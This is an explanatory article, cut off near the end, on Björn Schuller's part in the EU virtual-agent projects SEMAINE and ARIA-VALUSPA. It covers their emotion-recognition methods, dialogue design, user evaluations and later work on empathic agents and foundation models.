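# Björn Schuller's work on emotionally responsive virtual agents: SEMAINE and ARIA-VALUSPA

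## What were SEMAINE and ARIA-VALUSPA, and what was Schuller's part in them?

Björn Schuller (born 1975) is a German computer scientist who works on recognising emotion from the human voice. His field, affective computing, develops systems that recognise, respond to or simulate human emotion. Between 2008 and 2017 he took part in, but did not coordinate, two European Union research projects that built virtual agents, which are animated on-screen characters that converse with a user. SEMAINE produced four characters that react to how a person speaks and looks but understand very little of what the person says. ARIA-VALUSPA produced Alice, a virtual human who answers questions about Lewis Carroll's *Alice in Wonderland*.

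He took his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) in 2006. His official TUM profile, *Prof. Dr. Björn Schuller*, lists full professorships at Passau (2014–2017) and Augsburg (2017–2023) before he returned to Munich in 2023 as Professor of Health Informatics. He has also worked at Imperial College London since 2013 and is now Professor of Artificial Intelligence there. According to the Munich Center for Machine Learning's notice *Björn Schuller Featured in t3n on AI and Emotion Recognition* (2026), he has worked in emotion recognition for more than 25 years.

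Schuller also has a business interest in the subject. In 2012 he co-founded audEERING, a TUM spin-off that sells software that detects emotional expression in a speaker's voice. He was its chief executive and is now its chief scientific officer. In March 2025 the Munich robotics company Agile Robots (2025) announced that it had bought a majority stake in audEERING. At the time, audEERING had over 70 employees, and its chief executive was Dagmar Schuller, another co-founder.

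### The two projects

SEMAINE stands for "Sustained Emotionally coloured Machine-human Interaction using Nonverbal Expression", and ARIA-VALUSPA stands for "Artificial Retrieval of Information Assistants – Virtual Agents with Linguistic Understanding, Social skills ...". The dates and sums below come from the data sheets *SEMAINE* and *ARIA-VALUSPA* on Fabio Disconzi's website, which copies them from the EU's open data.

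| | SEMAINE | ARIA-VALUSPA |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 January 2008 to 31 December 2010 | 1 January 2015 to 31 December 2017 |
| EU programme | Seventh Framework Programme (FP7) | Horizon 2020 |
| Total cost | €3.60 million | €2.95 million |
| EU contribution | €2.75 million | €2.95 million |
| Coordinator | German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) | University of Nottingham |
| Other partners | CNRS (the French national research centre), Imperial College London, TUM, Queen's University Belfast, University of Twente | University of Augsburg, CNRS, Imperial College London, University of Twente, CereProc (Edinburgh), Cantoche (Paris) |

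There is strong evidence that SEMAINE ended in December 2010, although some accounts give 2011. The team's last software report, *Public access to interactive SAL system* (2010), by Schröder, Bevacqua and colleagues, accompanied the system's final release. It was due on 31 December 2010 and is dated 17 December. Michel Valstar, who worked on the project, also gives December 2010 on his University of Nottingham page. The later date may come from *Building Autonomous Sensitive Artificial Listeners*, a 2011 journal article by Schröder, Bevacqua and colleagues that is the fullest published description of the system.

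A smaller mismatch concerns the French partner, which the launch announcement, *I'm listening* (2008), lists as the University of Paris 8 and the data sheet lists as CNRS. By the time of the journal article, the French team members were at a CNRS laboratory at Telecom ParisTech.

### Conversation without understanding

The idea behind SEMAINE came from situations in which people converse well while exchanging very little information. According to Schröder and colleagues, chat-show hosts seemed to follow a simple strategy of registering the guest's emotion and replying with a phrase that revealed almost nothing but made the guest likelier to show more feeling. People at a loud party miss most of each other's words, yet conversation flourishes. People with no common language can interact at length by reading each other's emotional signs. Perhaps, then, a machine could take part in such conversations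 long before it could follow an ordinary one.

Around 2010, inaccurate speech recognition was still the biggest source of trouble in spoken dialogue systems, and a chat-show host's strategy avoids this problem. A machine that copies it has to recognise emotion from face, voice and gesture, and produce emotional expressions, which can be fairly stereotyped. It also has to judge when to take a turn and when to give a backchannel, the nod or "uh-huh" by which a listener signals attention while the other person speaks. It does not have to work out what the user means or compose new sentences.

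The team called this kind of agent a Sensitive Artificial Listener, or SAL. SALs talk a good deal, using phrases from a prepared script, but they count as listeners because they invite the user to disclose things and disclose nothing of substance in return.

The noisy party analogy is weak evidence by itself, because two friends shouting over music share a language, a setting and usually a history, and a machine has none of these. But the team checked the assumption before automating anything. In the early trials, human operators controlled the agent. Users rated conversations in which the operator could not hear them at all only slightly lower than conversations with full sound.

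The idea for the listener was already several years old when SEMAINE began in 2008. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, it came from ERMIS, a project under the EU's Fifth Framework Programme, and then from HUMAINE, a later network on emotion and computing. Roddy Cowie of Queen's University Belfast led HUMAINE and went on to work on SEMAINE. SEMAINE's task was to make the listener run without a human operator.

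Its more distant ancestor is ELIZA, the program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, which matched patterns in people's typed sentences and turned them into replies. Both ELIZA and SAL can draw a person into a long exchange with no real grasp of what the words mean, but their methods are nearly opposite. ELIZA depends on the keyboard, which reduces conversation to text that crude language processing can work on. SAL uses the signals that typing leaves out: facial expression, head movement and prosody (the melody, loudness and rhythm of speech). The SAL software does spot some keywords, but it uses them only as clues to emotion.

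The earlier Rapport agent was more similar to SEMAINE. It tracked a storyteller's head movements and prosody and responded with nods and shifts of posture, but it did not speak. As far as Schröder and colleagues knew, they were the first to build a full dialogue system that detected a user's emotion from both face and voice and acted in real time as both speaker and listener. Most of their software was also open source, unlike that of the earlier systems they reviewed.

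### Four characters and one rule

The SAL design describes a user's emotion on two scales that are standard in emotion research. Valence runs from negative to positive, and arousal from passive to active. Anger is negative and active, gloom is negative and passive, and high spirits are positive and active. The scales suit SAL because they cover any state a user is likely to show in casual talk, including mild or mixed moods with no obvious name.

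The same two scales define the characters:

- Spike is angry (negative and active).
- Poppy is effervescently happy (positive and active).
- Obadiah is despondent (negative and passive).
- Prudence is matter-of-fact and sits at the neutral centre of both scales.

The designers tried to write a calm, contented fourth character for the remaining corner, positive and passive. They gave up because they found that such a character did not lend itself to sustained engagement (how involved a user feels, or appears to an observer, in the conversation), and they used Prudence instead.

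Each of the four characters has its own preferred mood. When the user appears to share that mood, the software selects a phrase that approves and reinforces it. Otherwise, it selects a phrase meant to draw the user towards the character's mood. A user who sounds low may hear from Poppy, "There must be good things that you remember!" Spike may tell the same user that life is a war with winners and losers. Obadiah, whose preferred mood is low, may agree with the user by saying, "It wears you down, doesn't it?" Other criteria keep the conversation in order, for instance by limiting repetition and by asking for more when the user seems interested in a topic.

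This was the simplest rule the designers could find that produced interesting behaviour. An agent with a single preferred mood soon becomes boring, so they wrote several characters, each with its own preferred mood. Making one character move convincingly between moods would have been much harder. Instead, the user changes the mood by choosing a character to talk to and switching to another after a while.

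If the rule works as intended, a cheerful user should come away from Obadiah gloomier and from Spike angrier, even though the agents can seem sympathetic. Obadiah's reply to a gloomy user, for example, is a good fit for simulated empathy, which is behaviour that looks like a response to another's feelings, produced without any claim that the machine feels. CORDIS describes responses chosen to "propel" the user towards the state the system currently "wants" (the quotation marks around "wants" are CORDIS's own). From the start, the SAL design included both detecting a user's mood and steering it, which are separate abilities. Schröder and colleagues presented the four characters as a rational starting point for long-term research, to be replaced by more complex choices as the technology improved.

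### Who did what

SEMAINE's author lists are consistent with each other, though such lists are an imperfect guide to who did the work. *Towards responsive Sensitive Artificial Listeners* (Schröder, Cowie and colleagues, 2008) described the plan in October 2008, a few months into the project. It has six authors, one for each partner: Marc Schröder for DFKI, Cowie for Belfast, Dirk Heylen for Twente, Maja Pantic for Imperial, Catherine Pelachaud for the French team and Schuller for Munich. The final software report has nine authors, including Schröder but none of the other five. Its Munich authors are Florian Eyben and Martin Wöllmer.

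Schuller probably led the Munich share, with Eyben and Wöllmer doing much of the building. His movements at the time support this. According to iBUG's profile *Björn Schuller*, from his period as a visitor at Imperial, he headed TUM's Intelligent Audio Analysis Group from 2006, but lived in Paris from 2009 to 2010 while working at a CNRS speech laboratory, and visited Imperial in 2010. The 2011 article places him at Munich, which suggests that his part in SEMAINE was there rather than at CNRS or Imperial, which were also partners.

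The Munich group handled speech analysis. Its main product was openSMILE, a program that extracts features such as loudness and pitch from voice recordings, which Eyben, Wöllmer and Schuller published in 2010. The group also contributed emotion and keyword recognition. The consortium had expected to keep its speech recognition software closed but released it as open source too.

Most of what a user saw and heard came from other teams. Valstar and Hatice Gunes wrote the software that analysed the user's face and head movements. DFKI supplied the synthetic voices, through its speech synthesiser MARY, and the framework that connected the components. Pelachaud's team provided Greta, the animation software for the characters' faces. Twente was mainly responsible for dialogue, and the Belfast group under Cowie contributed the psychology, including much of the work on recording and labelling conversations.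 If a SAL character misjudged a user's tone of voice, the fault was probably in Munich's part of the system. The wider team was responsible for the characters' personalities and their rule about moods.

ARIA-VALUSPA began four years after SEMAINE ended, with some of the same people. Valstar, by then at Nottingham, is first author of the paper that presents Alice, and Heylen, Pelachaud and Schuller are co-authors. Unlike SEMAINE's agents, Alice was meant to give people information, so she had to deal with what users said as well as how they said it. The consortium had delivered her in English, French and German by the end of 2017, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*.

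Schuller took part in this project from Imperial, together with Eduardo Coutinho and Yue Zhang. Imperial received €440,715, about 15 per cent of the EU's funding. Augsburg was also a partner, but Schuller took up his chair there only in 2017, the project's last year, and the Augsburg researchers on the Alice paper are Elisabeth André, Tobias Baur and Johannes Wagner.

The Imperial group again worked on audio. *Ask Alice*, a 2016 demonstration paper by Valstar, Baur and colleagues, cites two publications for the agent's audio analysis, both co-written by Schuller. One is about recognising emotion from a combination of signals. The other, written with Amr Mousa, is about converting spelling into sounds, a step that speech recognition requires. The paper cites Valstar's own group for face analysis. Augsburg provided the software that processed sound and video together, CNRS and Cantoche offered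 alternative animation systems for Alice's body and face, and CereProc specialised in synthetic speech.

Schuller is an author of roughly half the papers from 2015 and 2016 on the project's data sheet, which makes his share look much larger. But those papers include studies of birdsong and of emotion in music, so the count is a better measure of how much his group published than of how much of Alice it built.

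## How did the Sensitive Artificial Listener work, and did people respond to it?

A user of SEMAINE's final system sat in front of a screen showing one character's face. A headset microphone picked up the user's voice, and a video camera filmed their face and head. Schröder, Pammi and colleagues report in *Come and Have an Emotional Workout with Sensitive Artificial Listeners!* that a typical laboratory session lasted about 20 minutes. Users were first briefed on the characters and their limitations. They needed this because the system worked with people who were willing to play along, and anyone could break it by not talking.

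Suppose a user has chosen Poppy, the cheerful character. Poppy asks, "Have you done anything interesting lately?" The user sighs and says in a flat, quiet voice that the week was boring.

### From a voice to five numbers

The Munich group's software first had to find where the user's speech began and ended. In a quiet room, it counted any sound above a set energy level as speech. For noisy rooms, the group provided a second detector that adapted to the conditions and could also be set to ignore the agent's own voice from the loudspeakers.

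The group's program openSMILE then computed 1,882 acoustic features for each stretch of speech, most of which came from summarising a much smaller set of measurements in many ways. Eyben, Wöllmer and Schuller (2010), in *openSMILE*, describe two stages. First, the program cuts the sound into very short frames and measures each one, for instance its loudness, its pitch and how its energy is spread across frequencies. Each measurement becomes a curve over time. Second, the program summarises each curve with statistics such as its mean, range, slope and number of peaks. A two-second answer and a ten-second answer therefore produce lists of the same length, which a learning algorithm needs. For the bored user, the list would include a low average loudness and probably a narrow range of pitch.

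Most of these measurements were already standard, but researchers lacked a ready-made tool that could compute them while a person was still talking, since many existing programs worked only on finished recordings. openSMILE processes sound piece by piece as it arrives and reuses intermediate results instead of computing them again. Researchers could run the same code in a published experiment and in a live agent. In benchmarks by Eyben and colleagues, one core of an ordinary 2010 processor needed about 26 seconds to extract 250,000 features from ten minutes of audio. The program continued after the project ended, and audEERING's documentation for *openSMILE* lists Schuller as one of four original authors.

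Next, a speech recogniser tuned for spontaneous and emotional speech produced a rough transcript, and the software checked it against a list of 200 to 300 keywords for each emotion scale. It recorded only whether each keyword was present, not the word order, so "boring" would register whether the user had said "boring" or "not boring at all". The recogniser also had models for laughs, breaths and sighs.

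The software turned the features and keywords into emotion estimates by support vector regression, a method that learns from examples to predict a number. Each example was a stretch of recorded speech with the score a human rater had given it. In the simplest version, the prediction is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Training sets the weights by ignoring any error smaller than a chosen margin and penalising larger errors by the amount they exceed it. It also penalises large weights, which would make the result more sensitive to quirks in the examples. If the margin is 0.1 and a rater scored a clip at -0.4, a prediction of -0.35 receives no penalty, while a prediction of -0.1 is off by 0.3 and receives a penalty of 0.2. The examples on or outside the margin are called "support vectors", and they alone determine the final weights.

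The Munich group trained one such predictor for each of five scales, each from -1 to +1. The scales were valence, arousal, expectation (how far the person seems to anticipate what is happening), power (how in control the person seems) and intensity (how far the person seems from cool rationality). A separate detector estimated the user's interest in the conversation.

The examples came from conversations that McKeown, Valstar and colleagues recorded with 20 students and members of the research team, described in *The SEMAINE Corpus of Emotionally Coloured Character Interactions* (2010). An operator in another room played all four characters in turn, for about five minutes each. The operator and the user looked into teleprompters with cameras behind the glass, which gave them the impression of eye contact. The operators improvised because scripts had made the talk stilted in pilot sessions.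 Users were not allowed to ask the characters questions.

Raters then watched the recordings and scored the user's apparent emotion on one scale at a time, moving a cursor up and down as it changed. The software learned from these ratings to predict how a user's emotion appears to an observer, so if a user hid sadness well, it would have learned to classify their voice as cheerful.

### Combining the voice with the head

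While openSMILE processed the voice, software from Imperial College London tracked the user's nods, shakes and other head movements and estimated the same five scales from them. It could also detect six facial movements, including a smile and a frown. According to the 2011 account by Schröder and colleagues, the system used these facial movements only to let the agent mimic the user, not to estimate emotion. In separate work on the same recordings, Eyben, Wöllmer and colleagues, including Schuller, did predict emotion from events such as smiles, head shakes and laughter.

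Each estimate carried a confidence value, and the software combined the estimates by an average weighted by confidence:

combined value = (value₁ × confidence₁ + value₂ × confidence₂) ÷ (confidence₁ + confidence₂)

To continue the invented example, suppose the software estimates the bored user's valence as -0.4 from the voice, with confidence 0.6, and as +0.1 from head movements, with confidence 0.2. The combined valence is (-0.24 + 0.02) ÷ 0.8 = -0.275. A plain average would have been -0.15, so the weighting pulls the result towards the voice estimate. If confidence in the combined result was too low, the software discarded it and kept its previous best guess.

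This works well only if confident estimates are usually good ones. Valence is hard to recognise from speech alone, and Schröder and colleagues warn that including valence in a speech component could improve the component's test score but make the whole system worse if the video provided better information.

### Choosing a reply and a nod

The dialogue software had to pick one phrase from the character's script. Several modules proposed candidates at once, each for a different reason:

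- After a long silence, one module offered prompts such as "Well?"
- Another followed up the agent's own last question, depending on whether the user's short answer sounded like a yes.
- A third matched keywords to broad categories, such as talk about the past or about the user's own feelings.
- A fourth used the sound of the user's turn, with classifiers trained on the operator recordings and on people's suggestions of good replies.
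- A fifth reacted to very high or very low arousal.
- The last supplied phrases that fit almost anywhere, such as "Really?"

Each candidate came with an estimate of its quality, which the software lowered if the character had used the phrase recently. The software then chose the candidate with the highest estimate.

For a bored user, Poppy's script has a line about good things to remember, and Spike's has one about winners and losers. Prudence, the matter-of-fact character, might say "You seem a bit flat", a line for users with low arousal. If the user were very excited, Obadiah could reply, "Don't get too excited."

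Arousal is the only one of the five emotion scales that has its own module in this list. Many of the other phrases would fit nearly any conversation, whatever the user felt. This makes the agent robust, since a wrong guess about emotion often does no harm, but it also makes it hard to measure how much accurate emotion recognition helps.

A separate component produced backchannels while the user was talking. When the user nodded or changed pitch, it triggered a response with a certain probability, under rules taken from earlier research on listening. The response could be mimicry, such as returning a smile, or a signal of something like agreement, interest or disbelief. The choice depended on the character and on the agent's "mental state", the developers' term for a stored record that the software updated from the user's behaviour. In the final software report, Schröder and colleagues show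 a setting for Poppy that gives mimicry and other responses equal weight. To show agreement, an agent might just nod, or it might nod, smile and say "m-hm". Speech took priority, so the agent did not produce backchannels in the middle of its own sentences.

### How accurate was the emotion recognition?

Schröder and colleagues correlated the combined estimates with the raters' cursor traces. A correlation coefficient of 1 means the two rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

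| Scale | Software with a human rater | Human raters with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Valence | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Expectation | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Intensity | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Power | 0.23 | 0.35 |

On valence and arousal, the software's scores correlated with a rater's about half as strongly as another person's did. Squaring the correlations for valence shows that the software accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in a rater's scores, and another person for about 26 per cent. On intensity, the software agreed with raters almost as well as they agreed with each other.

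These numbers are shaky because they come from only two test recordings, averaged over three raters. The comparison also slightly favours the software. The team trained a separate version for each rater and tested it on that same rater's scores, so each version could learn that rater's habits, while the human raters had no such training on each other's scores.

The human figures are low too, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the material. People in casual conversation show mild, mixed emotions, and observers disagree about them. Schröder and colleagues cite a comparison, co-written by Schuller, that also supports this explanation. On a two-way choice about emotion, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, standard speech technology was right 57.8 per cent of the time on SAL recordings, against 62.9 and 53.9 per cent on two other collections of natural speech.

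The table gives combined figures for voice and head, with no separate score for the Munich group's voice analysis. Schröder and colleagues report that valence, one of the system's two main scales, was hard to detect reliably from acoustic features alone. They found that adding keywords improved the results substantially, even though the recogniser got many words wrong. The system therefore relied on words to detect valence, although it was designed to do without language.

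### Trials with a human operator

Recognition this weak would matter less if the conversation could survive on very little information, which is what the early operator trials had tested.

In the earliest version, an operator sat in the same room as the user, chose phrases from a set of 20 to 30 on a screen and read them aloud in the character's tone of voice. Raters judged that most of the 22 users responded with genuine emotion, which was often intense. But the operators could understand the user's words, which the automatic system mostly could not.

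A second version removed that advantage. The operator sat in another room and clicked on phrases to play recordings of them, while the user watched coloured bars flicker in time with the voice. Each user talked to all four characters. The operator had full sound for two of them, and the team degraded it for the other two. At first, a filter let the melody of the voice through but hid nearly all the words, and the conversations hardly got worse. In the next stage, the team cut the sound completely, so the operator could only see the user's face, and users' ratings fell only slightly.

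Schröder and colleagues conclude that the operator, human or automatic, does not need to understand the user's speech in this type of conversation, as long as it can read the nonverbal signals well enough. That is a fair conclusion about words, but an operator with no sound also misses prosody, so the result slightly weakens the case for voice analysis, Schuller's speciality. Perhaps a human can read enough from the face alone, or perhaps the phrases fit so many situations that choosing the right one matters little. A trial with randomly chosen phrases could have distinguished between these explanations, but the team does not report one.

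### The final experiment

The last test used the finished system. Schuller co-authored the article reporting it, but Cowie's psychologists in Belfast probably ran the test, since it used the same recording arrangement as their earlier work. The 30 participants were psychology students taking part for course credit. Each talked to all four characters twice, once in the full system and once in a control version whose agents had flat voices and expressionless faces and gave no backchannels. The team varied which version came first.

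After each conversation, a neutral on-screen agent asked the user aloud how naturally the conversation had flowed, how often the character had said something out of place, and how involved the user had felt. Meanwhile, an observer in the next room watched the user's face on a monitor and traced how engaged the user appeared from moment to moment. At the end, users said which version they preferred.

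The full system did better on every measure. Of the 29 users who had a preference, 24 chose it, a split that would be very unlikely if users were choosing at random. The observer's scale gives a better idea of the size of the effect:

| Where the user's engagement stayed for most of the conversation | Full system | Control version |
|---|---|---|
| Top half of the scale | 93% | 86% |
| Top third ("quite engaged" or better) | 34% | 6% |
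| Top quarter | 14% | 0% |

Expressive agents could hold people's attention noticeably better than flat ones, but did so in only about a third of conversations. Most conversations with the flat agents still stayed in the upper half of the scale, perhaps because a student who has agreed to talk to a character for three minutes will usually make an effort.

Users also judged that the flat agents said out-of-place things more often. This is surprising because the team had disabled only the agents' emotional output, and both versions presumably chose their phrases in the same way. If so, a livelier delivery made the same kind of remark seem more fitting. Users' sense that an agent has understood them may therefore be a poor guide to whether it has.

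Among the characters, gloomy Obadiah scored best in the automatic system, generally followed by Prudence and then Poppy, while Spike's position varied by measure. Users had responded well to essentially the same Poppy and Spike scripts when an operator chose the phrases, so bad writing does not explain the differences. Overall, ratings for the automatic system were in a similar range to those for the earlier, operator-controlled one, but the comparison is loose because users of the earlier system heard recorded human voices and saw no animated face.

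The experiment's main weakness as a test of Schuller's contribution is that the control version removed the agent's expressiveness but left the emotion recognition running. Even if the Munich software had been nearly useless, the full system might still have done better because people prefer a lively face to a blank one. The control version did remove one use of voice analysis, since it had no backchannels, which changes in the user's pitch helped to trigger. Even so, the result cannot show how much of the benefit came from analysing the voice.

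A better test would keep the agent equally expressive but break the link between its behaviour and the user's. Others had already done this. The Rapport agent's nods and posture shifts earned better ratings when they responded to the user than when they did not, in experiments that Schröder and colleagues review. Jaime Acosta's 2009 doctoral thesis found the same for a spoken dialogue system that adapted its prosody to the user's emotion. These results make it plausible that SEMAINE's emotion recognition helped, but they concern other systems. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know which parts of SAL contributed. Switching components off one by one was technically difficult because nobody had designed the system for it.

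The engagement scores also depend on a single observer. The team chose this person because their earlier ratings of valence had closely matched the group average, which is somewhat reassuring, but valence is a different measure from engagement. The observer could not see the agent but could hear the interaction through the door, so they could probably tell from the voice which version was running, and this may have biased the scores. The users' own preferences do not depend on the observer, but users had tried both versions and may have guessed which one the researchers hoped they would like.

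The sample was narrow, with 24 women and 6 men, an average age of 23, and all but two participants from Britain or Ireland. Schröder and colleagues cite a study in which women rated an agent more highly when it smiled more, while men preferred less nonverbal behaviour, so a more balanced group might have liked the expressive agents less. Conversations lasted about three minutes each, too short to show whether the appeal would last with longer use.

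The team deliberately did not measure trust, reasoning that users should not trust a convincing Spike. It also did not measure whether users' moods moved towards the character's, although the scripts were written to make people gloomier with Obadiah and more cheerful with Poppy.

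## What did ARIA-VALUSPA add, and where did the approach lead?

ARIA-VALUSPA's agents look up information and pass it on in conversation, which the Sensitive Artificial Listeners did not do. If a user asks the agent Alice why the White Rabbit is in a hurry, she has to recognise the words, find the answer and say it. She can fail at this task by giving a wrong answer, even if her nods are well timed.

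The consortium wanted a framework that others could reuse to build different characters. Alice, the "speaking book", was one of two agents it planned. The other was for industry, and CORDIS reports that an unnamed multinational company agreed to sponsor it.

### From a question to an answer

The framework consists of three programs that run separately and send each other messages. Suppose a user frowns and asks, "Who is the Cheshire Cat?"

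The input program turns the user's speech into text, in English, French or German. It also uses the sound to estimate the user's age, gender and emotion, and to detect whether the user is speaking and whose turn it is. It uses the video to identify the user by face, locate points on the face, and estimate the head's position and the user's emotion.

The second program, the agent core, tracks the conversation, the agent's goals and its picture of the world. It queries a database about the book and decides which information to give and what else to convey, perhaps reassurance for a user who looks puzzled. It writes these decisions in Function Markup Language, a standard format for specifying what an agent means to communicate, but not how.

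The output program turns the message into speech, facial expressions and gestures. Because the format is standard, developers could switch between the project's two animation systems without rewriting the core. The University of Twente's project page, *ARIA-VALUSPA*, also lists a synthetic voice that can sound happy or cross.

### Meeting Alice

Valstar and colleagues planned their demonstration for visitors to a conference in Tokyo in November 2016. Alice appears on a large screen. When the software detects a new face, she can invite the person over, and once the visitor seems to be engaging with her, she greets them and introduces the book. She then tries to learn whether the visitor has read it or seen one of the films. Depending on the answer, she either fills in some background or goes straight to her own views, and the visitor can ask questions and offer opinions. The conversation lasts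 until the visitor has had enough or "until Alice gets bored with the user", which presumably means that a rule ends it when the visitor stops responding. If the same person returns later, the software recognises the face and Alice resumes the conversation.

A conference hall is a hard place for such an agent because visitors turn to talk to a colleague, a second person joins in, or someone walks off mid-sentence. When someone interrupts, the agent has to detect the interruption, decide whether to stop, and keep track of what it has left unsaid. It may then need to repair the conversation or change its plans. Valstar and colleagues considered this their most novel problem and wrote that nobody had addressed it before. Their paper describes what visitors would see but gives no figures for how often Alice misheard a question or recovered from an interruption.

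### Learning emotion from 50 labelled clips

Schuller's group worked on the shortage of recordings labelled for emotion, which holds back emotion recognition generally. Labelling is slow and expensive because several people have to rate each recording. In *Cooperative Learning and its Application to Emotion Recognition from Speech* (2015), Zhang, Coutinho and colleagues, including Schuller, proposed dividing the work between people and a machine. The machine labels the clips it can classify with high confidence, and people label the rest.

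For Alice's audio analysis, Valstar and colleagues cite a method that needs people to label clips only at the start. Zhang, Ringeval and colleagues, again including Schuller, describe it in *Multimodal Semi-Supervised Learning for Emotion Recognition*. Semi-supervised learning starts from a small set of labelled clips and a much larger unlabelled set. In its simplest form, self-training, a classifier learns from the labelled clips and predicts labels for the rest. Its most confident predictions are added to the training set as if they were human labels, and the classifier learns again from the expanded set.

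Co-training uses two classifiers, in this case one for the voice and one for the face. Each adds the clips it can label with confidence to the training data. If a smile is obvious on camera but the voice is hard to read, the voice classifier can learn from the face classifier's label.

Both methods can feed on their own mistakes, since a confident wrong guess stays in the training set and makes later guesses worse. Zhang and colleagues therefore put all the machine-labelled clips back after each round and chose again from the whole pool. The training set for the next round is

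L₀ ∪ Sᵢ

where L₀ is the set that people labelled, Sᵢ is the machine's fresh choice in round i, and ∪ joins the two. Sᵢ grows by 20 clips each round. The human labels stay fixed, while a clip that the machine mislabelled in round 3 can get a new label in round 4 or drop out.

The team tested this on recordings of French speakers working remotely in pairs on a task. They started with 50 labelled clips out of 967, and the classifier then had to decide whether arousal was high or low in 515 clips of other speakers. The score was the average of the percentages of high-arousal and low-arousal clips it classified correctly, so guessing would score 50. Plain accuracy would have been misleading, because a classifier that always answered "high" would have been right for 71 per cent of the test clips.

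The score rose from 71.5 to a peak of 76.5 with voice and face together, and from 69.8 to 75.0 with voice alone, so facial data added little by the end.

The new step adds less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract gives an advantage of at least 5 points over traditional semi-supervised methods, but 5 points is the improvement over the starting classifier. Ordinary co-training with voice and face peaked at 75.6, so the re-choosing step added 0.9 points. The peak is also the best test-clip score from 40 rounds, and a developer would not know in advance where to stop. The score after the last round was 75.4.

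Zhang and colleagues left out valence because they suspected a fault in how they had processed the ratings. ARIA-VALUSPA was one of four grants that funded the work, and the people in the recordings were talking to each other, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well Alice could judge a visitor's mood.

### Recordings of experts and novices

The project also needed examples of the kind of conversation Alice was supposed to have. SEMAINE's recordings, in which operators played moody characters, were little help, so the consortium recorded people who knew a subject well explaining it to people who did not. *The NoXi database* (Cafaro, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) presents the collection, whose name comes from "novice" and "expert". Schuller is not among the paper's eight authors.

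NoXi contains recordings of 83 pairs of people, made in Paris, Nottingham and Augsburg. The pairs spoke English, French, German, Spanish, Indonesian, Arabic or Italian, on topics such as sport, travel and video games. They talked through screens, as a user would with Alice, and the designers were particularly interested in interruptions. The designers also recorded depth data that the project did not plan to use, in case other researchers wanted it.

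Other researchers later extended the collection, which had been recorded at three sites in western Europe. *Multilingual Dyadic Interaction Corpus NoXi+J* (2024) adds sessions in Japanese and Chinese to study how cultural differences in nonverbal behaviour affect engagement and its prediction.

*Managing an Agent's Self-Presentational Strategies During an Interaction* (Biancardi and colleagues, 2019) describes its authors' earlier analysis of the NoXi recordings, in which observers judged experts who smiled to be warmer but less competent. Designers who want Alice, or any other agent meant to inform people, to seem both friendly and knowledgeable may have to compromise between the two.

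### Did people feel rapport with Alice?

No controlled user study of the *Wonderland* Alice appears to have been published. The demonstration paper reports none, and CORDIS's summary of the project's results lists software, recordings and 93 publications but no user trial. It is unknown whether people felt any rapport with her, or whether her reading of faces and voices contributed to it. A test would need more care than SEMAINE's did, because users might enjoy talking to Alice just for their love of the book. Researchers would have to keep her answers the same and vary only her emotional behaviour.

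The closest evidence concerns a different Alice, a virtual museum guide from the French partner's laboratory. This guide used some of the same technology, including the Greta animation software, but had separate funding, and Schuller was not involved. *Adaptation Mechanisms in Human–Agent Interaction* brings together three experiments with 71, 75 and 101 visitors to a Paris science museum, who each talked to the guide for about three minutes.

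In the first experiment, the guide chose her gestures, smiles and wording based on the visitor's facial expressions. Visitors found her more competent when she adapted in order to seem competent than when she chose at random, but adapting to seem warm had no clear effect. In the second, she switched between styles such as ingratiating and intimidating to keep the visitor engaged, but this did not improve visitors' ratings of the conversation. In the third, software trained on NoXi adjusted her head, eyes or mouth to the visitor's movements from moment to moment. Only adapting the mouth, mainly in response to smiles, reliably made visitors feel more involved and find her friendlier.

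The second experiment, which Biancardi and colleagues report in full, is the most relevant to rapport. On a five-point scale, groups' average ratings were at most 2.75 for their relationship with the guide and at most 2.25 for how much she resembled a person. Some visitors called her "creepy". The researchers acknowledge that her strategies were not designed to build rapport, so the low scores do not show that an agent designed to do so would fail.

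The guide registered only whether an answer was positive or negative, and visitors hadn't been told this. Those who spoke a lot soon found that she ignored their questions, and they all gave her the lowest possible score for resembling a person. Quieter visitors gave her 2.16 on average. SEMAINE's users, who had been told about the characters' limits beforehand, tolerated agents that barely understood them. People probably can't be expected to be as patient with an agent that is presented as a guide, which supports ARIA-VALUSPA's decision to put effort into language.

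### The Empathic Virtual Agent Challenge

Seven years after the project ended, Schuller was still working on recognising what the user feels, an early step in the process. Ringeval, Schuller and colleagues (2024) set up a competition called the Empathic Virtual Agent Challenge. According to its website, *EVAC 2024*, an empathic agent must at least recognise spontaneous emotion as well as words, respond with suitable timing and style, and give insightful feedback while understanding the user's replies. The first edition tested only recognition, using recordings of people speaking French with a virtual agent.

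One of the two tasks in EVAC 2024 used five scales: arousal, novelty, intrinsic pleasantness, goal conduciveness (whether events help the person towards a goal) and coping (how able the person is to deal with them). Most of these describe how someone judges a situation, which could give an agent more to respond to than a positive or negative mood. Entrants had to predict either one value per recording or a value every tenth of a second. They received no transcripts of the test recordings, so to use the words they had to rely on speech recognition, which makes errors.

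The organisers scored entries by the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation between the predictions and the reference ratings, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are their means. The CCC is stricter than the correlation that SEMAINE's developers reported because it also penalises consistent errors, such as rating everyone as happier than they are. Suppose the predictions follow the ratings perfectly but are always 0.3 too high, and both have a standard deviation of 0.3. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the CCC is only 0.67.

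### From components to general-purpose models

SEMAINE and ARIA-VALUSPA both built an agent from specialised parts, each with its own method and often its own labelled data. Schuller now argues that some of those parts are becoming unnecessary because of foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data that can attempt tasks they weren't specifically trained for. He co-wrote an early test of this idea on ChatGPT, *Will Affective Computing Emerge from Foundation Models and General AI?* (2023).

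*Affective computing has changed* (Schuller, Mallol-Ragolta and colleagues, 2026) places this in a longer history. Researchers first designed features by hand and fed them to methods such as support vector machines, as SEMAINE did. Deep learning then let networks learn the features from data, and later methods also automated the design of the networks. Since the latest change, developers may no longer need emotion-labelled data for training, though they still need it for testing.

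The team tested general models on two recognition tasks without giving them any examples. Each task had seven possible answers: fear, anger, happiness, sadness, disgust, surprise and neutral. The scores are averages over the seven categories.

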